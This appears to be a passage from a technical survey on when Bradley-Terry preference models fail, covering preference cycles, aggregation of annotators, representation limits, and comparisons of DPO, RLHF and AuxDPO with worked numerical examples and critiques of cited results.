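It is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry score fits the preferences, except possibly on pairs that have no chance of being drawn. The definition requires the log-odds to have a finite average square, which rules out preferences that are completely certain.

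Their main theorem bounds the lowest excess risk that any score in a given class can reach:

lowest excess risk ≤ (1/8) · (approximation error) + triangle-curl / 24.

Among all scores, not only those in the class, s* is the one whose score gaps come closest to the true log-odds in squared error. The approximation error is the smallest mean squared difference between the score gaps of s* and those of a score in the class. The proof has three steps.

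- On a single pair, the expected logistic loss is lowest when the score gap equals the true log-odds, and its second derivative is at most 1/4. A gap that is off by e therefore costs at most e²/8.
- The score s* of a response is its average log-odds against a randomly drawn response. The errors that s* leaves are uncorrelated with every possible set of score gaps, so squared errors add up as in Pythagoras's theorem: the error of any score is its distance from s* plus the error of s* itself.
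- The mean squared error of s* is exactly one third of the triangle-curl, and 1/8 times 1/3 is 1/24.

In the example with three probabilities of 0.73, s* gives A a score of 2/3, B a score of 0 and C a score of −2/3. The gaps are 0.67 between A and B, 0.67 between B and C, and 1.33 between A and C. The true log-odds are all 1, so s* spreads the inconsistency of 1 evenly over the three pairs. If each draw picks the three responses with equal probability, three draws are all different with probability 2/9. A triple with a repeated response always sums to zero, so the triangle-curl is 2/9, or about 0.22, and the bound is 0.0093. The lowest excess risk any score can reach is 0.0074, with fitted probabilities of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.80.

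The bound is much looser when preferences are lopsided, because the curvature of the loss is then far below 1/4. For the annotators who click at random on 2% of comparisons, the triangle-curl is 0.76 and the bound is 0.032, about sixteen times the true value of 0.0020.

A lower bound shows that some loss is unavoidable. If every true preference probability and every probability that the scores can produce lies strictly between δ and 1 − δ, then

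lowest excess risk ≥ (δ² / 6) · triangle-curl.

Wills and colleagues meet this condition by clipping scores to lie between −B and B. With B = 3, δ has to be below 0.0025, and the lower bound is about a millionth of the triangle-curl. A bound this small proves that the loss isn't zero but gives little idea of its size.

The triangle-curl depends on the preferences and on how the developer samples responses, not on the model, so a larger network cannot reduce it. Wills and colleagues show that for networks with ReLU activations, the approximation term goes to zero as depth and width grow, though slowly in high dimensions. If prompts and responses together have 100 dimensions and s* changes at a bounded rate, doubling the width lowers the bound on this term by about 3%. Another theorem adds the error from having finitely many labels, which shrinks with more data.

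Combining the result with the square-root inequality between accuracy and excess risk gives a bound on pairwise accuracy. With unlimited data and capacity, accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(triangle-curl / 12). In the example with three probabilities of 0.73, this bound is 14 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because the fitted score orders all three pairs correctly.

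### A cycle of three responses

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the simplest example of a cycle. Response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each comparison is between two responses drawn uniformly and independently from these three.

Each log-odds is log 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 · log 2, or 2.08. Its square is 4.32, and multiplying that by 2/9 gives a triangle-curl of 0.96. The resulting bound is 0.040.

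The true excess risk can be calculated directly here. The loss is convex in the scores, and rotating the responses (A to B, B to C, C to A) leaves the problem unchanged. Averaging any score over its three rotations therefore gives a constant score whose loss is no higher, so the best fit ties all three responses and predicts 1/2 for every pair. The excess loss on a pair of different responses is the KL divergence from a probability of 2/3 to one of 1/2, which is 0.057. Two thirds of draws give different responses, so the excess risk is 0.038.

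The same calculation for other strengths of preference gives:

| Probability on each side of the cycle | Triangle-curl | Triangle-curl / 24 | True lowest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0032 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 |
| 0.55 | 0.081 | 0.0034 | 0.0033 |
| 2/3 | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

For weak cycles, the bound is almost exact. If the probabilities differ from 1/2 by γ, the excess risk is about (4/3) · γ², so halving the violation cuts the excess risk to about a quarter. This is about as good as a stability result gets, since small violations add very little risk and the excess risk has no jumps.

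The best fit ties the three responses at every strength of preference, so it doesn't indicate which one the policy should favour. With finite data, a chance surplus of labels on one side breaks the tie. Ties also reduce accuracy. At a probability of 2/3, giving half credit for ties, the constant score is 11 percentage points below the best possible accuracy. The ranking A, B, C gets two of the three pairs right and is only 7 points below the best, although its logistic loss is higher than the constant score's.

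### What the fitted score recovers

The tie depends on comparing all pairs equally often. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit minimises an average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. The data collector chooses these weights, perhaps without noticing.

In the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, suppose the dataset compares A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs. The fit then gives A a score 0.13 above C's and 0.27 above B's. If the dataset compares B with C twice as often instead, B scores highest, and if it compares C with A twice as often, C scores highest, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases.

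How much this matters depends on how hard the developer optimises the policy. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a policy trained on the first of these scores answers A 38% of the time, close to an even split. With β = 0.1, it answers A 75% of the time. In the weaker cycle with probabilities of 0.55, A's lead over B shrinks to about 0.08, and the policy with β = 0.1 answers A 47% of the time. A KL-penalised policy therefore changes gradually as the violation grows, and only a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response can switch abruptly from one response to another.

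When the dataset compares all pairs equally often and the scores are unrestricted, minimizing the loss makes the sum of each response's fitted win probabilities equal the sum of its actual ones. A response with a higher score has a higher fitted sum, so the fit ranks responses by their average win rate. This is the same ranking that the Borda count, a voting rule, would produce. Dong and colleagues note that earlier work on RLHF had already identified this connection.

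Even without a cycle, ranking by average win rate can put another response ahead of the one that a majority prefers to each alternative. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, A beats C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.9. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B's win rates add up to 1.35 and A's only to 1.10, so the fit puts B first, with a score 0.36 above A's. The triangle-curl is 1.07 and the excess risk is 0.032, slightly less than in the cycle. Whether B is the wrong answer is debatable, since its large lead over C may mean that people like it a lot, but a developer who wants the majority's choice would not get it.

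When a dataset's winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt, the score that Pukdee and colleagues prove to exist has a simple form. If the winners come from a distribution p₊ and the losers from a distribution p₋, it is

s(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)).

Suppose winners and losers are independent, and A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the winners and 20%, 30% and 50% of the losers. A then wins 0.5 · 0.3 / (0.5 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.2), or 0.71, of its comparisons with B. The scores are 0.92, 0 and −0.92, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability, σ(0.92 − 0) = 0.71. Conversely, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, some dataset with independent winners and losers has exactly the same preference probabilities.

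This lets developers guarantee that the assumption holds, but it can then hold for uninteresting reasons. If a developer takes all winners from a strong model and all losers from a weak one, a Bradley-Terry score will fit the dataset exactly. That score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, which may not be what people value in it.

The definition also covers only pairs that can appear in the data. If a dataset contains only two responses to each prompt, there are no triangles to check, and some score fits its preferences perfectly. Any failure of the assumption would then be in comparisons that nobody made. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data for future work.

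### How consistent annotators add up to inconsistent preferences

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each group of annotators has consistent preferences. Suppose there are three equally large groups, and each follows the Bradley-Terry model with rewards spaced 3 apart. The first group ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B with probability 0.95, while the second almost always prefers B. The pooled probability that A beats B is therefore 0.64, and by symmetry B beats C and C beats A at the same rate.

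Strong, opposed preferences can violate the single-score assumption badly, but disagreement among people with mild preferences barely violates it. If the rewards are 1 apart, the pooled probability is 0.527, and if they are 0.1 apart, it is 0.50004. For small gaps, the excess over 1/2 grows with the cube of the gap.

Pooling causes a second problem that triangle-curl does not detect. Suppose 60% of users value A at 2 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. B is better for users on average, with a mean value of 4.0 against 1.2 for A. But the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group picks B nearly always, so A wins 53% of comparisons and gets the higher score. With only two responses, the triangle-curl is zero and the fitted score reproduces the pooled preferences perfectly. This happens because a probability can't rise above 1 however strongly someone feels,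 so the second group's strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, measures the resulting loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method delivers. In the example, a policy that always answers A has a ratio of 3.3. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, analyses the distortion of preference learning, using a separate Bradley-Terry model for each user. According to *Mind the Gap*, their result shows that DPO has high distortion and in effect acts as a Borda count. The original theorems guarantee only the recovery of a reward that explains the pooled choices. Low distortion is a stronger property, which a developer needs in order to satisfy users on average, and no reduction in triangle-curl provides it.

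### When everyone agrees and the score does not

Unanimity, which social choice theorists also call Pareto optimality, is a weaker requirement than serving average interests. If every annotator prefers A to B, the fitted reward should rank A above B. The fit meets this requirement when scores are unrestricted and all pairs are compared equally often. If every annotator values A more than B, then A wins more often than B against any third response and also wins their direct comparison. A therefore has the higher average win rate, so the fit ranks it above B.

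Standard fitting methods can violate unanimity when the reward is restricted. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows this for rewards that are linear in fixed features, even when the annotators' own values are linear in the same features.

A small example shows how this can happen. Responses differ in length and accuracy. All annotators give accuracy a weight of 1, but 70% of them give length a weight of +10 and the other 30% give it −10. The dataset contains three kinds of comparison in equal numbers:

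- The first response is 3 units longer and equally accurate. It wins 70% of the time.
- The first response is 1 unit longer and 5 units less accurate. It also wins 70% of the time, because the length preferences swamp the accuracy preferences.
- The first response is equally long and 1 unit more accurate. It wins 73% of the time.

A linear reward has to fit data in which a 1-unit advantage in length wins as often as a 3-unit advantage. To do so, it gives length a weight of 0.31 and accuracy a weight of −0.06. It therefore scores the less accurate response higher in the third kind of comparison, although every annotator prefers the more accurate one.

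If the three kinds of comparison came from separate prompts with two responses each, an unrestricted score would fit all of them and respect unanimity. The failure therefore comes from the combination of disagreement and limited capacity. Dong and colleagues report that later work restored unanimity and agreement with majorities by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. Other methods drop the Bradley-Terry model.

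### Why a richer representation can expose a cycle

Reward models usually turn a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute a score from it, so responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that the excess risk of such a model splits exactly into two parts.

The embedding loss is the information lost by merging responses that people treat differently. It is the mean KL divergence from each pair's original preference probability to the average probability over all pairs that share its embeddings. The agreement cost is the mean KL divergence from these averages to the probabilities that the score produces.

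In the three-response cycle, Dong and colleagues describe the responses by two binary features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges A with C. B loses to A with probability 2/3 and beats C with probability 2/3, so its average win probability against the merged response is 1/2. A constant score fits these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and all of the excess risk, 0.038, is embedding loss. If the embedding keeps both features, it preserves the cycle, so the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.038.

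This is why a richer representation can reduce agreement. Dong and colleagues prove that adding dimensions to an embedding while keeping the existing ones never raises their lower bound on embedding loss and never lowers a lower bound on the weighted frequency of visible cycles. They conclude that the best embedding size depends on the dataset and may not be the largest.

The first part of this is well supported, but the conclusion about the best size needs care, because cycles alone are not a good reason to limit an embedding. In the example, the total is 0.038 under both embeddings, and only its division changes. If the finer embedding contains all the information in the coarser one, and the model can compute any score from it, then the model can reproduce every reward that the coarser embedding allows, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. (This argument doesn't apply to the lower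 bound of Dong and colleagues, which covers only rewards whose probabilities are no more extreme than the averaged preferences, a restriction that changes with the embedding.) If an experiment finds the lowest total at an intermediate size, as theirs often do, the cause must be something else, such as overfitting, incomplete training or a score head that can't compute every function, and these are good reasons to limit an embedding.

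Dong and colleagues also analyse training the embedding and the reward together over several rounds, each of which shifts the response distribution towards high-reward responses. They prove that this process can settle only where all remaining responses have the same reward. This follows almost directly from their update rule, which repeatedly multiplies probabilities by the exponential of the reward, without a reference policy to limit the shift. The result has limited relevance to standard RLHF, which penalises departures from a fixed reference and so can settle while responses still have different rewards.

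### One gap for two kinds of error

The extra term that can stay in the bound of *Mind the Gap* when the Bradley-Terry model or realisability fails is called the minimizability gap. For a class of scores it is

Using one score for all pairs, instead of the best score in the class for each pair, raises the lowest achievable average loss by (lowest average loss that one score in the class achieves) − (average over pairs of the lowest loss that the class achieves on each pair separately).

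In the second term, the model can assign a different score to every pair. In the three-response cycle with unrestricted scores, this term equals the best possible loss, and the first term is 0.038 higher. This gap is the floor that triangle-curl bounds.

The gap applies to any class and any loss, but it can be positive either because the class is too limited or because no single score can represent the preferences. The linear reward for length and accuracy, for example, has a positive gap that a richer class would remove. A developer who knew only the gap could not tell whether a bigger model would help. They could tell from triangle-curl, which measures only the part of the gap that no richer class can remove.

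*Mind the Gap* proves that the minimizability gap can also be zero when the model is useless. Suppose every score in the class rates two near-synonymous responses almost equally, but people always prefer the second. A score of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69, only slightly above the lowest in the class, and the gap is zero because there is only one pair. If ties count in favour of the first response, however, the zero score is wrong every time. A score can therefore have nearly the lowest loss in its class without any guarantee of accuracy.

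This is consistent with the inequality that Wills and colleagues use to get from excess risk to accuracy, because they compare the model with the best possible predictor rather than the best one in its class. For the two near-synonyms, the best possible predictor's loss is close to zero and the excess risk is 0.69, so the inequality correctly places no limit on accuracy. A low loss relative to the same architecture's best run is therefore no evidence of a small excess risk. *Mind the Gap* proposes a loss that requires a minimum score difference to deal with this problem, though it acknowledges that no score can represent cyclic preferences.

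### Does the smallest violation cause a jump?

Guo (2026), in the University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that any departure from the Bradley-Terry model makes preference learning abruptly, not gradually, harder. The violation size γ is the largest difference between a true preference probability and the one predicted by the best-fitting reward. According to the thesis, learning from n responses whose rewards differ by at least Δ takes on the order of n · log n / Δ² comparisons when γ is zero. For any γ above zero, it gives a lower bound of order n²/γ² and an upper bound of order n² · log n / γ². If this were right, the premise that small violations have small effects would fail for the number of comparisons needed.

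The lower bound grows without limit as the violation γ approaches zero, then drops to a finite number at exactly zero. For 500 responses, leaving out constants, the bound is 25 million comparisons when γ is 0.1 and 25 trillion when γ is 0.0001. By this formula, a developer with worse annotators could need a million times fewer comparisons, which does not make sense.

In the proof sketch, each label follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability 1 − γ, and an adversary controls the rest. An adversary who controls more labels can always imitate one who controls fewer by drawing the extra labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so the number of comparisons needed in the worst case can't fall as γ grows. But whatever the constants, the lower bound at a small enough γ exceeds the upper bound at γ = 0.1, so the two bounds cannot both be true for worst-case noise of this kind.

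The steps in the sketch also lead to a different formula. Guo bounds the information in one useful comparison by a multiple of Δ²/γ² for small γ, assumes that a fraction 4/n of comparisons are useful, and requires total information proportional to n. Dividing this total by the average information per comparison gives a bound proportional to n²γ²/Δ². Because the violation γ is in the numerator, this bound goes smoothly to zero as γ does. Leaving out constants, it exceeds the Bradley-Terry rate of n · log n / Δ² only when γ is above √(log n / n), which is 0.11 for 500 responses.

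Even the factor of n² is doubtful. The share 4/n in the sketch comes from the fact that only comparisons involving either of two neighbouring responses reveal their order. That is equally true when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, so it can't explain a change at zero misspecification. The sketch also compares the information needed to order all neighbouring pairs with the share of comparisons that helps order just one pair, even though the remaining comparisons help order other pairs.

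A task can require an enormous number of comparisons to order every neighbouring pair in the ranking correctly, as the sketch requires, but very few to reach a low excess risk. In Guo's own illustration, the rewards are 0.008 apart, so people choose the better response 50.2% of the time. Fitting the two in the wrong order, with the gap reversed, gives an excess risk of 0.00003. With gaps this small, an adversary who controls 1% of the labels can even reverse the majority on a pair, and then no number of comparisons of that pair reveals the order of the rewards.

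In Guo's simulations with 100 responses, the number of comparisons needed rises from 1,847 at γ = 0 to 15,329 at γ = 0.01. With 500 responses, it rises from 19,412 to 387,241. These results suggest that ranking many close responses gets considerably harder under the simulated noise. As Guo acknowledges, they don't show a jump at zero, because any experiment has to use a particular nonzero violation.

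The thesis also claims that RLHF tolerates violations better than DPO, losing at most a multiple of γ² where DPO loses at least a multiple of γ. Guo assumes, without proof, that the class of reward models contains one within a multiple of γ² of the true reward, and concludes that RLHF finds it. But RLHF may not select that model even if the class contains it. An explicit reward model and DPO maximise the same likelihood on the same labels, and with enough capacity both converge to the log-odds in those labels, including any errors. If annotators click at random on 2% of comparisons, both methods learn a reward gap of 0.98 where the true gap is 1, and a wider reward network just fits the wrong gap more closely.

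The size of the claimed loss for DPO also depends on how loss is measured. With two responses, an even reference policy and β = 1, training on a reward gap of 0.98 instead of 1 lowers the KL-regularised objective by only 0.00005. Near the optimum, this loss grows with the square of the reward error, so an error proportional to γ produces a loss on the order of γ².

In Guo's simulation with γ = 0.1, RLHF reaches an expected reward of 0.886 with a wide reward network, compared with 0.824 for DPO. With a narrow network, RLHF reaches 0.831 and DPO 0.817. RLHF's advantage may be real in that setting, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

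Guo then argues that real preference data are deep in the hard regime, because published annotator agreement rates correspond to a γ between 0.06 and 0.14. Agreement rates can't establish this, because a dataset can have low agreement even when γ is zero.

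## Models that cannot express the policy the theorem promises

Even when a single score explains people's choices perfectly, the guarantee can fail because the network may be unable to represent the policy that is optimal for that score. Gopalan and colleagues study this failure under otherwise ideal conditions, with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and training that reaches the exact minimum of the DPO loss.

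### How DPO selects a reward

Each setting of a network's parameters gives one implicit reward. A complete reward function has one number for every combination of a prompt and a response, while a network with d parameters can reach at most a d-dimensional surface in the space of such functions. When the true reward lies off that surface, DPO settles on the closest available fit, which is the point on the surface that minimises

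sum over all pairs of n(pair) · KL(true preference probability ‖ fitted probability),

where n(pair) is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses.

### Three responses and one parameter

In Gopalan and colleagues' main example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1.

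Apart from an additive constant, the implicit rewards of the three responses are t, −t and 0, where t = βθ. The true rewards don't have this form, because response 3 would have to lie exactly halfway between the other two. Any single pair can still be fitted perfectly, but each needs a different t:

| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of t that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | −1 | 2t | −0.5 |
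| 1 against 3 | 1 | t | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | −t | −2 |

If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, t approaches 1. With β = 10, this gives θ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. DPO has made the best response the least likely and lowered the expected reward from the reference policy's 1 to 0.968, even though every label came from the assumed model.

Gopalan and colleagues simulated a dataset with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each remaining pair. DPO moved in the wrong direction, to θ = 0.40, with an expected reward of 0.895, which matches the formula above with β = 1. IPO and DPOP, two variants of DPO, also moved in the wrong direction, to θ = 0.10. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO moved in the right direction, to θ = −0.43, and the expected reward rose to 1.17.

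The failure therefore occurs only when the dataset is lopsided. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ becomes positive only when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. A developer who drew both responses in each pair from the reference policy would compare all three pairs equally often and avoid the reversal. The reference policy gives every response a probability of 1/3, so poor coverage is not the cause. The failure also differs from the better-known problem that DPO can lower the probabilities of both winning and losing responses, because here the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it.

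The mistake lowers expected reward more when β is small. In this example, t doesn't depend on β, but θ is t/β, so a smaller β moves the policy further. With β = 0.1, DPO trained on the 50-5-5 dataset gives response 1 with probability 0.98, for an expected reward of 0.98. A different θ would give response 2 almost every time, for an expected reward of about 2.

### What a small violation does

The rewards in this example are far from anything the policy can express. Subtracting 1.5 from each gives −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, but the last number would have to be 0 for the policy class to express them. This error of 1.5 is larger than the reward gap between responses 1 and 2. Gopalan and colleagues don't work out what happens when the error is smaller, but a short calculation gives the answer for this policy class.

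Let the true rewards be −h, h and e, with h above zero. Response 2 is then better than response 1 by 2h, and the violation size is |e|, the distance of response 3 from the midpoint. The values of t that fit each pair are:

- −h for response 1 against 2
- −h − e for response 1 against 3
- e − h for response 2 against 3

The loss on each pair is convex in t and lowest at the value listed. Whatever the comparison counts, the total loss is therefore lowest between the smallest and largest of the three values, and so within |e| of −h. If |e| is below h, all three values are negative, so for any dataset response 2 stays more probable than response 1 and the expected reward stays above the reference policy's. A reversal requires a violation |e| larger than h, as in the original example, where h is 0.5 and |e| is 1.5.

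The amplification factor for t is therefore 1, and the effect on the policy's value is smaller still. For large β, the best policy in the class has t close to −h and improves on the reference by about h²/(3β) in the KL-regularised objective. An error of up to |e| in t lowers the objective by at most about e²/(3β), so DPO loses at most a share (e/h)² of the available improvement. If the violation is one fifth the size of h, the loss is at most 4% of that improvement.

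If responses 1 and 2 are nearly tied, h is tiny and a tiny violation can reverse their order. As in the earlier results on near-indifference, the reversal matters little, because the loss in value is still at most about e²/(3β).

The amplification factor of 1 does not hold for every policy class. Suppose response 3's probability is proportional to e^(0.9θ), so that the parameter affects it almost as much as it affects response 1. Let the true rewards be −h, h and −0.9h + e. If e is zero, the policy can express these rewards exactly. A change of 1 in t changes the gap between responses 1 and 3 by only 0.1, so fitting this pair gives t = −h − 10e. The amplification factor is therefore 10, and a violation of size h/5 can move t from −h to h.

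But such a large effect requires an extreme dataset. When the rewards are small, a pair's influence on t is proportional to its count times the square of the difference in how θ affects the two responses. With e = −h/5, the dataset would have to compare responses 1 and 3 more than 400 times as often as responses 1 and 2 to make t positive, even if it never compared 2 with 3. A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, and Gopalan and colleagues do not estimate an amplification factor for it.

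### Why an accurate reward model prevents the loss

Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the expected reward in this way, however limited the policy class is. The reference policy is in the class and has zero KL penalty, so the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective must score at least the reference's expected reward. Since the penalty is never negative, that policy's expected reward must be at least as high too. If the reward model is wrong by up to ε on each response, the expected reward can fall by at most 2ε. Comparison counts affect this bound only through ε.

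In the three-response example with β = 10, RLHF with the true reward gives θ = −0.053 and an expected reward of 1.018.

This comparison favours RLHF because its reward model can express the rewards 1, 2 and 0, while DPO's implicit reward can't. If the reward model were limited to rewards of the form t, −t and 0, it would fit the same t as DPO, and the second stage would return the same policy. RLHF therefore loses its advantage when its reward model has the same limits as the policy.

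### Adding variables to imitate RLHF

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO to obtain the RLHF policy without training a reward model. It relies on an approximation for large β, where the trained policy stays close to the reference. RLHF then changes the parameters by approximately

(1/β) · F⁻¹ · g.

Here g is the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the parameters, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's probabilities change as the parameters change. In the example, g is −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ is −0.5/β.

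Only g depends on the reward, so any change to the reward that leaves g alone also leaves the RLHF policy alone, to this approximation. Adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 is such a change. The true rewards can therefore be split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy can express the first part as an implicit reward with t = −0.5, while the second part has no effect on the RLHF solution. AuxDPO adds a trainable offset to each response's implicit reward and allows only combinations of offsets that leave g unchanged. The offsets can represent the second part, so the model fits every pair exactly and the counts no longer affect the result. In the simulations, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20 with both the lopsided and the balanced dataset.

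That is exactly the large-β answer, but the simulations correspond to β = 1, where the approximation is rough. Maximising the true objective at β = 1 gives θ of about −1.0 and an expected reward of 1.42. The KL-regularised objective is 1.15 at that optimum, 1.12 for AuxDPO and 1 for the reference policy. AuxDPO corrects the direction of the change but covers only about half the distance to the optimum. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the approximation errors shrink as β grows, but training with a large β hardly changes the model.

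They tested AuxDPO on three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. On two benchmarks, they measured how often a model gave the correct or preferred response a higher score than the alternative, after training either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one. They also had the 8-billion-parameter model answer the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks:

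| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's advantage was also clear when training was limited to the last block of the network or a small adapter, as one would expect if limited capacity causes DPO's errors.

These results show that AuxDPO is useful, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation behind it. The language-model experiments don't include two-stage RLHF, so they can't show whether AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF policy. There is also a problem with the constraint on the offsets, which requires the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, each multiplied by its offset, to sum to zero. The largest model had 8 billion trainable parameters, while UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs. With far more parameters than responses, the gradients will usually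 be linearly independent, so only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO again. Gopalan and colleagues add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero, so the trained version satisfies the constraint only approximately.

The same independence means that, at least for large β, the network can reproduce any reward on its training responses. The limited capacity in the theory then concerns the vast number of responses outside the dataset. On the training pairs, the network is not forced into a compromise that the counts could influence. The offsets may instead help by accounting for part of each label, so the policy fits individual labels less closely. Gopalan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

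### Which of the two models is too limited

RLHF needs a reward model that can express the true reward and a policy model that can express the optimal policy, whereas DPO needs only the policy model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) works out which method performs better when either model is not expressive enough. The paper assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data, exact training and response pairs drawn from the reference policy. It compares policies by their KL-regularised objective under the true reward. It also considers online DPO, which collects comparisons between new responses during training.

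| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can express the true reward | Can express the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Can express the true reward | Too limited | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO does no better and is sometimes worse, even online |
| Too limited | Can express the optimal policy | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF does no better and is sometimes worse |
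| Too limited | Too limited, and expresses the same rewards as the reward model | RLHF and DPO give the same policy; online DPO sometimes beats both |
| Too limited | Too limited, but expresses more rewards than the reward model | Either can win |
| Too limited | Too limited, and expresses fewer rewards than the reward model | Either can win |

One example proves the results in both rows where a single model is too limited. Three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the features of the third lie halfway between those of the other two. With one feature, the policy class is the same as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. The values of t that fit the three pairs are 0, 1 and −1. The dataset compares all pairs equally often, so the opposing values cancel and DPO stays at the reference policy for any β.

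RLHF with the true reward can do better by favouring response 1 or response 2, since either choice makes response 3 less likely. With β = 0.1, it reaches an objective of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO. If this limit applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the fitted reward is the same for all responses and RLHF stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

RLHF has an advantage in the first version only when β is below 1/3. Above that, the reference policy is already the best in the class, because the KL penalty for moving exceeds the gain. The large-β approximation behind AuxDPO misses this case. The derivative of the expected reward is zero at the reference policy, so AuxDPO would stay there too, even at β = 0.1.

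The table is of little use to a developer whose models are both slightly misspecified, because it shows only whether each model is misspecified, not by how much. In one of the constructions where DPO does better, the policy class contains every distribution except the optimal one, so it counts as misspecified even though it contains policies arbitrarily close to the optimum. To choose between methods, the developer needs to know how large the violations are, as in the calculation with h and e.

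It is also hard to tell which row describes a real system. Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the optimal probability of each token depends on the rewards of all possible completions, weighted by their probability under the reference policy. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, so a reward model may be large enough for its task when a policy of the same size is not.

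Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a separate model of harmlessness as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited and lost to it when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse when both were limited, which they attribute to the reward model being especially weak. The pattern fits the theory, although in the runs with a strong reward model RLHF optimised the true reward directly while DPO received only comparisons.

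Limited data can have a similar effect even when the reward model and the policy could both express the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, where only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the optimal policy also depends on the value of the possible second tokens, which makes nearly all the features matter. They prove that with n comparisons, the squared reward error can be as low as about k · log d / n for a reward model, but is at least about d/n for DPO once n exceeds about d². If d is 1,000, k is 10 and n is a million, these bounds are about 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

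The smaller error requires a search over sets of features, which is generally infeasible for large d. For a computationally practical method, Shi and colleagues prove only a bound of about √(k · log d / n). With the same numbers, this bound is 0.008, above DPO's 0.001, so it doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method. Their experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons is more direct evidence. Explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of comparisons fell.

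### Whether the optimal policy must favour the preferred response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition. They claim that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one in every pair. By the closed-form solution, the optimal policy satisfies

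log-odds of the preferred response under π* = log-odds under π_ref + (reward gap)/β,

where the log-odds compare the preferred response with the other one. The condition fails when the reference policy favours the worse response so strongly that the reward can't make up for it.

The RLHF-optimal policy can favour the worse response without breaking the DPO derivation. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1, β is 1, and the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.9. The RLHF-optimal policy then gives A a probability of 0.23, which violates the condition that the better response be more probable. With many Bradley-Terry labels, 73% favour A, and the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is exactly 1, which also gives A a probability of 0.23. The two methods agree because the derivation depends on how far the policy moves from the reference, not on which response is more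 probable.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra holds without their condition. But they argue that the two objectives differ, because the DPO loss always falls as the preferred response becomes more probable, whereas the RLHF optimum is finite. This is true when a pair has only one label, or all its labels agree, and the network can fit that pair independently of the others. In that case, though, DPO differs from RLHF even if the reference policy is perfectly balanced and the condition holds. When the labels reflect the preference probabilities, the occasional labels favoring the other response give the loss a finite minimum, and the methods agree whether or not the condition holds. The condition therefore doesn't determine whether the methods agree.

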